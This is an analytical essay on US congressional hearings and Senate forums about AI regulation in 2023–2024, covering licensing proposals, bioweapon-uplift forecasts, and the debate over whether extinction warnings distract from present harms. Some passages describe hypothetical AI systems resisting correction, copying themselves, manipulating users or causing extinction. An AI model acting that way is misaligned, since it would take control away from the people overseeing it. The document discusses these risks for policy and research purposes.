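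Ossoff also pressed Altman to define which models would need a licence. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though officials would have to change the figure as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs, or help create novel biological agents. Capability is closer to what people are worried about, but while computing power is easy to count before training starts, capability can be tested only after the model is built, when someone could already steal it.

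Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, doubted that making companies label generated pictures required a licensing scheme. Altman agreed, saying licences were meant for the approach to AGI, not for what models could do today. Senators whose questions had been about songs, elections and children were coming to favour a remedy that its main advocate had designed for a different problem. The law firm Pillsbury lists Graham and the Democrats Dick Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency at the hearing.

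Marcus would have gone further by requiring a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration conducts for medicines. Developers would have to show that a product's benefits outweigh its harms before releasing it to, say, a hundred million people. An agency would monitor the product after release and could recall it. He also favoured an international body for AI safety research, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent and thought the United States could get other countries to follow such rules because of its power over the supply of advanced chips.

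Montgomery opposed all this. IBM wanted "precision regulation", which meant governing the use of AI in particular settings and "not regulating the technology itself". Congress would define which uses were high-risk and write the strictest rules for those. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with a machine and, for high-risk uses, publish assessments of how their systems performed, including tests for bias. The European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, took much the same approach. PBS's *Watch live* had already noted, based on her prepared remarks, that she disagreed with Altman and Marcus.

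Graham asked Montgomery whether the country needed a new agency for AI. She said she did not think so, and he replied that he could not understand how anyone could say that about perhaps the most transformative technology ever. She later explained to Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields and that waiting for a new agency would delay action against present harms. She also reminded Hawley that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring is already responsible, whether or not it used software. Under friendlier questioning from Booker, she agreed that one could imagine needing a specialised agency, which brought her closer to the others' position by the end.

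Hirono raised the main difficulty with IBM's approach when she pointed out that the same model will write a joke for one person and help another commit election fraud. A rule based on use is therefore hard to apply to the company that made the model. Licensing also has a gap. Suppose a bank uses a small scoring program that rejects creditworthy Black applicants, while a laboratory trains a very large model that could explain how to make a virus more dangerous. IBM's rules would cover the bank, however simple its software, but might not cover the laboratory until somebody put the model to a listed use. Altman's licence would cover only the laboratory. The senators treated the two plans as alternatives, partly because Graham wanted a yes or a no, but a legislature could adopt both.

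### Whether licences protect the leaders

Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large corporations ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. The obvious suspicion is that a market leader who asks for licensing expects to get a licence and hopes that others will not.

When Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked about the perils of an agency, Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which the government appears to act but little changes, and the burden is so heavy that "only the big players can do it". Hawley thought agencies usually ended up controlled by the interests they were supposed to watch. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked, proposing a federal right for anyone harmed by AI to go to court. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade and that existing law has gaps, for instance on mass-produced misinformation. A lawsuit also needs a plaintiff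 who has already been harmed, so it is a reasonable remedy for a defamed professor but a poor one for an engineered pandemic.

Altman had answered the objection before Marcus raised it. He told Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that a law should not impose burdens that a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not. Start-ups, university researchers and people who share their models openly would stay below the threshold and face lighter rules.

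A licensing threshold would spare most small companies the expense of a licence. Suppose a licence costs $5 million in testing and legal fees. A university team with a $1 million budget could not pay that, but the threshold would exempt it. A company at the frontier could pay easily. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who testified in July, put the cost of training a large model at $100 million, so the licence would add 5 percent.

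The answer is weaker for a company that wants to overtake OpenAI. Such a company would pass the threshold just as it became a serious competitor, and its release dates would then depend on an agency's approval. A year's delay would probably hurt it much more than the fee. The agency's fairness would depend on who wrote its tests, and most of the people who knew how to write them worked for the companies. Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to run the agency, and Altman offered to send him names.

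Altman also told Booker that only a few companies could afford to train the most advanced models in any case, and that having fewer to watch was an advantage. Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, found the concentration "really terrifying". If Altman was right about costs, licences would not have created the concentration, though they might well have prolonged it. Altman told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, which removes one motive for wanting protection, although a chief executive may still want his company to win.

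Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, worried instead that companies would "run circles around" a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. This seems the better objection for anyone who takes catastrophic risk seriously, since a licence from an agency that cannot test the model would reassure the public without protecting it.

Hardly anyone at the hearing wanted to stop AI development. Hawley asked about an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, that had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus said he had signed it "spiritually, not literally" and would rather pause mass deployment than research. Altman said OpenAI was not training a GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he thought audits and safety standards mattered more than a fixed pause. Blumenthal warned that adversaries would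 keep developing AI, and Booker said that nobody was pausing.

### Amodei's three kinds of risk

When the subcommittee met again on 25 July, Blumenthal had changed his emphasis. He said people in Connecticut kept telling him that AI was "scary", and that the image of a machine out of control held their attention. In his opening statement, he now spoke of possible human extinction as an existential threat that many experts had mentioned. He still described job loss as "one of potentially the worst nightmares".

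The panel helped produce this change. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists three witnesses: Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff; Bengio, of the University of Montreal, whose research had helped make modern AI possible; and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who had worked for a decade on how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. All three were worried about loss of control, and none thought it a distraction. Only five senators attended, so they could ask several questions in a row on the same point.

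Amodei sorted the risks by when he expected them. He said the short-term risks, including bias, privacy and misinformation, were already present. The medium-term risks would come from people misusing AI systems as the systems got better at science and engineering. The long-term risks concerned whether models might threaten humanity once they became "truly autonomous". He spent his five minutes on the medium-term risks because they combined "imminence and severity".

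Focusing on biological misuse was a clever choice because it gave the senators a catastrophe predicted to happen within the next presidential term. They also didn't need a theory of AI motives to understand the threat, since a terrorist would already have the intent and would use the AI to get the knowledge he lacked.

Amodei argued that some steps in producing a biological weapon require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks and that takes a high level of specialised expertise, which is part of what keeps the public safe. He said Anthropic had studied the matter for six months with biosecurity experts and found that current AI tools could fill in some of these steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". A "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems he expected in two to three years suggested a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing pieces, enabling many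 more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

Amodei's evidence was the study and the reaction of the government officials whom Anthropic had briefed, all of whom found the results disquieting. In his spoken statement, he did not say how many steps the models had managed, how often they were wrong, or how an expert with a search engine would have done by comparison. There was good reason to withhold these details, which would be useful to an attacker, but their absence left the senators with little evidence beyond the word of Amodei, whose company markets itself partly on its concern for safety.

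The extrapolation is the weakest stage. A model that answers half of a list of questions may answer nearly all of them two versions later, or it may stay stuck on those that depend on practical skill. The last stage also requires more than knowledge, because an attacker has to obtain materials, handle them without dying, and spread the result. Amodei had said that lack of knowledge was only one of the protections against an attack.

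He asked for secure supply chains for chips and models, mandatory safety tests before release, and public funding for the science of testing, which he said was in its infancy. He feared that without good measurement, regulation would be "a rubber stamp".

Bengio said that researchers who had once put human-level AI decades or centuries away, himself included, now thought it could come within a few years or decades, and that five years would be too short to prepare. He told governments to look at who has access to a powerful system, whether it acts as its makers intend, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. He estimated that the right rules could cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of a hundred, but did not explain how he had arrived at that figure. He said rules would not eliminate the risk, so he also wanted laboratories under multilateral oversight to work on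 defences.

Russell explained why a machine might do harm that nobody intended. He called this the King Midas problem, after the king who was granted his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. In his example, social media companies trained algorithms to maximise clicks, and the algorithms learned to do it by manipulating users. He said the problem is harder with large language models because they learn by imitating people and probably pick up human goals in the process, and nobody knows what those goals are. He wanted a compulsory off switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves, and forced recall of any system that breaks the rules. He favoured recall because the threat of losing a product would give a company a strong reason to find out how it works.

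This covers a fair part of the loss-of-control argument, including the steps about training and wrong objectives that Clark did not get to finish explaining to Sherman in 2019. Russell did not have time in his opening to explain why a system with a wrong objective would resist correction. He quoted Alan Turing's 1951 warning that people should expect machines to take control, which gave senators an eminent authority for the conclusion but not the reasons for it.

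### What the senators took from it

Blumenthal's first question was about the 2024 election. The witnesses talked about faked recordings and tailored propaganda, and Russell said that software could write a separate disinformation campaign for each of a million people "before lunch". Hawley then asked who owned Anthropic. He cited press reports that Google had invested $300 million for at least a tenth of the company, which Amodei thought broadly correct. Hawley said "the true nightmare" would be two or three corporations controlling AI. He also entered into the record a newspaper article about the toll on workers who clean up ChatGPT's output.

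The senators did return to catastrophic risk, and Blumenthal pursued it energetically. He asked about countermeasures, off switches and mandatory accident reports, and got agreement on all three. In another round of questions, Amodei's point about supply chains led to a discussion of what would happen to chip production if China invaded Taiwan. That subject had little to do with bioweapons, but it was one Congress knows how to legislate on.

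Blumenthal was less careful with the dates. Amodei had said the biological risk was two to three years away, but Blumenthal said in his opening statement that it was two years away and might be less. Later he told the witnesses that they all agreed superhuman AI was perhaps "just a couple of years away", and imagined such a system deciding on its own to create a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water. He had applied a forecast about terrorists using chatbots to machines that act on their own. Neither Amodei nor Bengio told the chairman that he had misunderstood. Amodei said truly autonomous models were further off than the biological risk, though possibly not by much, and Bengio said it could be a few years or a couple of decades.

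At the end, Amodei dated the biological forecast to 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024. He said "we're gonna have a really bad time" if nothing was in place by then to restrain what people could do with AI systems.

### The forecast three years later

The three years ended in July 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic had published a system card, a report on abilities and dangers, for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

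Amodei was therefore right that the danger would grow. In 2023 he reported only "the first nascent signs of danger", and by 2026 his company considered the danger serious enough to depend on safeguards. But he had warned that AI might fill in all the missing pieces for many more actors. Groups with plenty of resources needed the least help to begin with, and the public evidence for his wider claim remains thin. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of whether untrained people can do the practical work better with a 2026 model than without one.

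No such attack has come to light, but this does not show that the warning was wrong. Amodei described a substantial risk if AI was left without restraints, not a certain outcome, and companies have since put restraints on their models. Such a warning is hard to disprove because the person who made it can credit the precautions when nothing happens. Anthropic's own assessment still deserves some weight, since a company that only wanted to vindicate its chief executive would have had no reason to report a threshold that its model failed to cross. The same judgment from an independent evaluator would deserve more.

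### Other panels in June and September

A House session held between these two shows how much a hearing depends on the committee. On 22 June, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, chaired by the Oklahoma Republican Frank Lucas, held "Artificial Intelligence: Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). The witnesses were Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation; Dewey Murdick, who ran a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University; Rumman Chowdhury, a fellow in responsible AI at Harvard; Shahin Farshchi, a venture investor; and Clement Delangue, head of Hugging Face, whose website lets people share AI models freely.

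Lucas's title implied that the country should advance AI, whereas Blumenthal called his hearings "Oversight of A.I." and asked about rules. In July Bengio told the Senate that governments should stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models to the public, because anyone could cheaply retrain them for bad purposes. Delangue's business depended on the release of models. The two would have made an excellent panel, but because the subject was split between committees, they appeared a month apart before different chambers.

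Blumenthal and Hawley held their third hearing, "Legislating on Artificial Intelligence", on 12 September to discuss their own framework for a bill. They heard from William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Dally told them that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", since the algorithms were public and anyone could send software across the world at the press of a button. His point holds for software but much less for the chips NVIDIA sold, which Altman had identified in May as a way for the United States to set rules for everybody else.

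### Leach's study of the hearings

The subcommittee held three more hearings under the same general title in 2024: one on journalism, one on election deepfakes and one with former company insiders. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six and concluded that speculation about AI's benefits had obscured its present harms. If she is right, AI's harms competed for attention with its promised benefits in these hearings more than near-term risks competed with catastrophic ones.

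Leach used thematic analysis, in which a researcher marks passages in a text and groups them under recurring ideas. She went through 15 hours of testimony, marking statements of one to six lines and writing memos on what shared understandings of AI came up in the hearings. She found three that industry witnesses put forward and senators adopted.

One shared understanding Leach identifies is that AI has great potential benefits. Altman talked of curing cancer and dealing with climate change, while admitting that current systems could do neither, and Russell put the value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more. Altman's written testimony, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), also promises "tremendous possibilities for humanity". Leach argues that senators dropped the qualifications and repeated such claims as if they were proven. Another shared understanding is that AI is inevitable, as in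 Dally's genie metaphor, so slowing it down seems pointless. The last is what she calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies building AI serve American values and that strict rules would help China. She argues that together these ideas excuse legislators from dealing with energy use, environmental damage, discrimination and faulty output.

She also writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but her figures are inconsistent. She gives 21 witnesses in her account of her method and lists 21 in her appendix, but elsewhere says industry representatives made up ten of sixteen. In the appendix, she classes eight of the 21 (38 percent) purely as technology industry. Adding the three with a mixed label, including Marcus and Bengio, makes 11 (52 percent), and adding two who had left the industry makes 13 (62 percent). This last share is almost the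 same as ten out of sixteen, so the inconsistency matters little if one accepts the widest definition. But that definition includes Bengio, who wanted the government to restrict the companies, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who appeared at the insiders' hearing. "Overwhelmingly" is too strong, though even the narrowest share is more than four times the long-run share of corporate witnesses in Congress.

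Her quotations from the senators give a less reliable picture than her count. To show that they accepted the promised benefits, she quotes Durbin's list of good uses up to the words "The list goes on and on." His next sentence in Hendrix's transcript begins "And then of course, the danger", which he called profound as well. She quotes Booker as excited about what the future holds, but he immediately added that the destructiveness of recent technologies "is what really concerns me". Her passage from Blumenthal in July mentions cures for cancer, but in it he also says of AI's productive uses that "we haven't really talked about them much", which fits poorly with her claim that talk of benefits had crowded out everything else.

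Leach does the same with Altman, presenting his wish to protect small companies and open-source work as a case for "unfettered AI development". Moments later in the same answer, Altman proposed a threshold above which systems would have to be "licensed in a very intense way". He may not have been sincere, but licences that an agency can revoke would restrict development.

The May hearing as a whole does not fit her conclusion well either. The senators spent most of it on elections, copyright, privacy, children and jobs, and both Marcus and Altman remarked on how little had been said about the long term. Her case is stronger on the harms she cares about most. The environment came up in May only in passing, when Marcus mentioned the energy needed to train a separate model for every country. Discrimination, which had taken up much of a House hearing in 2019, got a few sentences, mainly from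 Padilla and Montgomery. Nobody on the May or July panels had come mainly to present evidence of it, as Buolamwini had in 2019. The choice of witnesses is a simpler explanation for this than a shared belief in progress.

Leach's claim about inevitability is better supported. Blumenthal and Booker dismissed a pause as unrealistic with hardly any argument, and in July Blumenthal compared the industry to a gold rush and again said a pause would not happen. But he drew the opposite conclusion from the one she describes. He wanted law enforcement because the companies would not stop by themselves.

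Coding by theme can show that an idea occurs in a set of hearings and how people used it, but it cannot by itself show that one group got the idea from another. Leach does not count how often each theme appeared or was challenged, and she does not report that a second reader coded the same material. She also set out to look for understandings that rested on visions of technological progress or on industry's view of the public interest, so finding them is not very surprising. A test of influence would compare what the senators said about AI before and after they met the witnesses, or compare these hearings with others on the same subject where no company testified.

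On 16 May, Blumenthal spoke of curing cancer and modelling the climate in his opening remarks, before Altman spoke. He may have got the idea elsewhere, or Altman may have influenced him earlier, through the written testimony or in person. Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for meeting senators privately, and Booker recalled sitting down with Altman before the hearing, but no transcript of those meetings was available to code.

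## The Senate's closed forums and the claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms

On 13 September 2023, the day after Blumenthal and Hawley's third hearing, more than 65 senators met privately with the heads of several of the largest American technology companies. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, had invited them to the first of nine AI Insight Forums. He ran the series until 6 December with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana.

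Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings could not keep up with AI. The four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group gave a more specific reason in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024): AI does not fit within any one committee's jurisdiction, and the people who work on different parts of it seldom talk to each other.

### Discussion without a transcript

The four senators acted as moderators, and participants could challenge one another directly instead of waiting for a member's five-minute turn to ask questions. Each participant could file a statement of up to five pages in advance. At the first forum, other senators could submit questions only in writing. The forums were closed to the press, so most of what the public knows about the discussions comes from prepared statements and what participants told reporters afterwards. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum'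 Tracker* (Miller, 2023) collects much of this material.

Without cameras, senators had less reason to make speeches, but they also had no record to hold anyone to. Altman's offer of a licensing scheme in May is in a transcript that anyone can quote against OpenAI, but only the people present would remember an offer he made in September.

The guest list for the first forum drew the most criticism. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* (2023) counted 13 technology chief executives among the 22 expected guests, including Altman, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who was on the list, wrote that it severely underrepresented universities and advocacy groups. She suspected that officials wrongly assumed such groups knew less about the technology. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had helped write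 the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said, "We don't let the fox design the henhouse." Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that billionaires were lobbying Congress "behind closed doors with no questions asked", and Hawley complained about "all these monopolists" telling senators how to regulate them.

The critics were right about researchers. Of the 31 people on the working group's list for that day, only Raji appears with a university affiliation, while 17 worked for a technology company or had once led one. But six others came from unions and civil-rights groups, so people who could speak about present harms were included.

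Later forums were more balanced. Miller counted 108 attendees at the first six, including 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. Industry's share, about 41 percent, was still far higher than is usual in Congress, where corporations and trade associations together supplied about 15 percent of witnesses between 1960 and 2018. Fewer senators came to the later sessions, and only two besides the hosts attended any part of the forum on doomsday scenarios.

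Five of the nine forums dealt mainly with harms that were already happening or close at hand. They covered jobs, "high impact" uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, and copyright and transparency. At the forum on high-impact uses, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that some products, such as software that judges job candidates from video, may not work for anybody, which is a more basic defect than bias. Dominique Harrison, who studies racial equity in technology, wanted to say more about discrimination by banks' algorithms but did not get a second turn. The sixteen participants shared two hours, and several told Miller's publication that the head of Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, got a notable amount of that time. Miller does not list extinction among the session's topics, so it can't be what kept Harrison from speaking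 again.

### The doomsday forum of 6 December

The eighth forum was called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Its 17 participants included Bengio and Russell, who had testified in July; Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic; Andrew Ng and Martin Casado, two prominent investors in AI; and Janet Haven of Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects. Aleksander Mądry, who had testified before Mace's subcommittee in March and now ran OpenAI's preparations for dangerous capabilities, also took part. The participants had an hour to discuss risks and an hour to discuss solutions, or about seven minutes per person in total.

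Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, asked whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly pathogen or could surpass even the smartest people. He told participants not to compare AI with electricity or nuclear power, saying it was more dangerous than electricity but, in most of its uses, less dangerous than nuclear power. He then gave each participant thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)", their probabilities that AGI would end in disaster or go well.

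Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a figure in the double digits but thought precision pointless, because even a chance as low as that of flipping two heads in a row would be unacceptable. Russell rejected the question, telling Miller that doom is "not a probability, it's a decision problem", because people's choices will determine the outcome. He also said that several participants had answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with money in AI. Nobody outside the room can check this, and people may invest in AI because they already believe it is safe. Still, participants had thirty seconds to answer and no definition of "doom", so their answers were bound to reveal more about their loyalties than about their reasons.

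Okezue Bell, president of the nonprofit Fidutam, said one of the most contentious topics was whether AGI should be the main doomsday worry. His group argued that discrimination and disinformation could "snowball" into existential dangers. Some participants raised the suspicion that alarm about AI was a tactic to keep competitors out, and others told Miller that attendees quickly dismissed it.

### Bourgon's case and Omaar's

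The written statements show the disagreement more clearly. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, started from the premise that developers will soon build AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Language models had become much more general within a few years, and a growing number of researchers expected human-level AI within a decade. He expected AI to go on to surpass people at scientific research, persuasion and strategies for gaining power, as quickly and permanently as software had at chess.

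Bourgon's other premise was that nobody knows how to make such a system want what its makers want. Developers design a learning procedure that produces trillions of numbers, which work together in ways the developers do not understand. He described this as growing an AI rather than building one. People have wiped out other species without hostility, because human goals conflicted with what those species needed. Bourgon concluded that if companies build smarter-than-human AI before solving this problem, the most likely outcome is human extinction. He added that present systems pose no such threat.

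In five pages, more room than a hearing would have given him, he explained why a powerful system might have the wrong goals, but not why it would prevent people from correcting them. Readers have to infer the reason from the comparison with extinct species. Chess is also a favourable example, because a program can play millions of games against itself and learn at once whether it has won, whereas a scientific idea may take years to prove right or wrong.

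Bourgon wanted an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI, or allow anyone else to, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. To enforce this, he proposed a registry of where advanced chips are, tighter export rules for them and, eventually, a small number of monitored computing centres with no exemption for any country's military. In the United States, a new office would license frontier models. Until it existed, companies would have to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the government's new AI Safety Institute, which could stop development in an emergency. In a footnote to the copy on the Senate's website, Bourgon noted that President Biden's recent executive order on AI clearly required companies to report test results but did not clearly require them to run tests, so a company could avoid an awkward report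 by not testing.

Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, mostly attacked the way people talk about the danger. Her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* began with the investor Ian Hogarth's phrase "God-like AI". She argued that such religious language makes scientists look reckless and hinders sober discussion. Her main comparison was with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Before and after it started up, people feared it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It didn't, and she thought halting the research to avoid a hypothetical disaster would have been a mistake.

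The collider scare was a false alarm, but it is a poor comparison for AI. Physicists could answer the fear with evidence, because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. Nobody has a comparable record for machines more capable than people, and Omaar did not claim otherwise. She listed ways in which advanced AI might cause an existential catastrophe, through accident, misuse or disruption of the nuclear balance, and accepted that legislators cannot tell which experts are right. She did not argue that AI will be easy to control, so she left Bourgon's second premise unanswered.

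She proposed an institute modelled on SETI, the organisation that searches for signs of extraterrestrial life. It would define AGI, devise tests for it, watch for its arrival and plan whom to notify. Companies could take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could send it information.

Omaar and Bourgon disagree most about whether a warning will come in time. If AGI stays controllable for some years after it appears, an institute that detects it would give governments time to act with little disruption, and Bourgon's coalition would have delayed valuable technology for nothing. If Bourgon is right that people would lose control soon after AGI appears, the institute's warning would come too late to prevent a disaster. Both wanted better tests of what AI can do, and senators could support testing without choosing between them.

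### What the senators took away

In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) listed points he thought everyone could agree on. He said that government needed guardrails for "short-term risks like bias" as well as for long-term ones, and that federal support for alignment research, which studies how to make AI do what people intend, was key to reducing existential risk. He also said that competition among open-source developers could improve safety if the leading companies were more open. Probably not everyone agreed with that, since Bengio had urged the Senate in July to stop companies from releasing more large models.

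Schumer told reporters that the panelists had been calmer than many public warnings about AI. Young said it would be easy to sort risks into "doomsday level" and everything else, but that there were "many gradations in between". He wanted a vocabulary and a method for measuring them. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that Bourgon spoke of a need to deal with election misinformation as well as superintelligence. His written statement mentioned that image generators might soon ruin his wife's graphic-design business. Bourgon testified again in 2026.

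### The roadmap of May 2024

In late November Schumer was promising AI legislation within months. By the end of December, Fortune (2023) reported, he was calling a comprehensive bipartisan bill "exceedingly ambitious". In May 2024 the working group published a 31-page roadmap of recommendations for committees to turn into bills.

The recommendations fill 16 pages. Near-term harms to workers, consumers, voters and artists take up the most space, about seven pages. Support for innovation takes up four and a half, national security three, and a section on safeguarding against AI risks one and a half. The senators were most definite about funding, calling for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI innovation, a figure from an earlier national commission. Schumer told reporters on the day of the first forum that someone there had asked for the same sum.

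The senators were vaguer about harms. They supported a strong federal privacy law and asked for legislation against AI-generated child abuse images, but elsewhere they mostly encouraged committees to "consider" or "explore". On bias, they acknowledged that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact", nearly five years after Buolamwini had presented the error rates she found to a House committee.

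The working group treated catastrophic risk no better. It asked committees to consider rules based on what models can do, and to decide when a model should need testing before release. AGI came up only in the section on national security. There, the senators wanted intelligence agencies to keep monitoring adversaries' work on AGI, and they asked committees to define it, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and then devise a policy. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) sorted the recommendations into funding, new legislation and further study, and put the request for an AGI policy under further study. The recommendations do not mention alignment research by name, although Schumer had called it key in December.

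Critics objected that spending had come before rules. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails". SecurityWeek quoted Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who took part in the second forum, as saying it was "not enough to focus on investment and innovation". If anything drew attention away from present harms in this document, it was the promise of AI, as Leach concluded about the Senate hearings, and that promise drew attention away from extinction risk too.

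### The argument that extinction talk is a distraction

Many critics hold that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The argument is strongest as a claim about how legislatures spend their time.

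Committees have few hearing days and few expert staff, so a morning spent on extinction can't be used to hear a witness on hiring software. If aides then spend weeks drafting a licensing scheme for machines that do not exist, they have even less time for present harms. Legislators may also feel that they have dealt with AI after holding a famous hearing about it.

Talk of speculative danger also benefits the companies. A company that warns its product might one day overpower humanity is advertising how powerful the product is. The warning shifts attention from what the company has already done to what a machine may do in future. It also makes the company's own people the obvious experts, as when Altman offered to suggest who might run a new AI agency.

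The victims of present harms are already identifiable. A committee can call the Uber drivers who lost their accounts to faulty face recognition and examine their evidence. If time is short, it seems reasonable to deal with demonstrated injuries before predicted ones. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) adds a complaint from outside the rich countries that wealthy people in the global North worry about future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It still accepts that existential risk deserves some attention.

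### Replies to the argument

The point about companies' motives is the easiest to answer, because Bengio, Russell and Bourgon do not sell AI models, and a company can profit from a warning that is true. If Russell's account of the doomsday forum is right, those who put the risk at zero had money in AI, which is hard to reconcile with the industry exploiting fear of extinction. The philosophical paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) addresses the claim that existential-risk talk creates hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the fast development that followed made people worry. It concedes that executives could distract legislators by resisting regulation and recommending that companies regulate themselves.

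The same laws can often address both kinds of risk, though the argument assumes that they need different ones. Independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and clear liability would help with both a biased lending model and one that can design pathogens. Clark made much the same point in 2019 when he told Beyer to begin by measuring existing systems. At the doomsday forum, several participants said that work on short-term problems would build the institutions needed for long-term ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further and argues that present harms can make an existential catastrophe more likely. For example, fake videos could destroy trust in public-health officials before an engineered virus appears, so a committee that dealt with the videos would reduce both dangers. This gives even someone who fears extinction a reason to fund work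 on disinformation first.

Only some measures address both present harms and catastrophic risks. Monitoring computing centres does little for a tenant whom an algorithm has rejected, and a rule on tenant screening does nothing to stop a pandemic. A committee has to choose between such measures, and the fact that present harms already have victims does not settle the choice. Legislators regulate nuclear reactors without waiting for a meltdown, because an accident would do too much damage to put right.

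The best reply to the claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms comes from before 2023, when extinction hardly came up in Congress. Even then, Gomez and Meadows, who agreed that biased face matching was a problem, found no solution. Disagreement over remedies and resistance from companies were already enough to block a law. Extinction talk may have made matters worse since, but removing it would not by itself have helped the people Buolamwini described.

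### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) of the University of Zurich tested a version of the claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They recorded their hypotheses and methods publicly in advance.

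Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening text, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

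If extinction talk distracts people, those who read the existential headlines should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences, with p-values corrected for testing many hypotheses at once in the last column. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they believe an effect is real.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control | Adjusted p-value |
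|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

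Six of the seven differences are in the opposite direction from what the distraction hypothesis predicts, though only one is statistically significant. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 points in perceived impact, fits the hypothesis, but it narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants in every group of the third experiment still thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

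The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about the whole public debate, because by February 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of the campaign of extinction warnings that began in 2023. The experiments measured only the effect of five more headlines.

### Why public concern does not settle a committee's agenda

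A person can rate every danger at ten out of ten, but a committee has limited hearing time to divide among them. A chair with ten hearing days might divide them in proportion to her concern. If she rates deepfakes at 8 and extinction at 3, deepfakes get about 7.3 days. If a frightening briefing then raises her ratings to 9 and 5, deepfakes get only about 6.4 days, even though she is more worried about them than before. A survey like Hoes and Gilardi's would count her as evidence against distraction, despite the hearing time that deepfakes lost.

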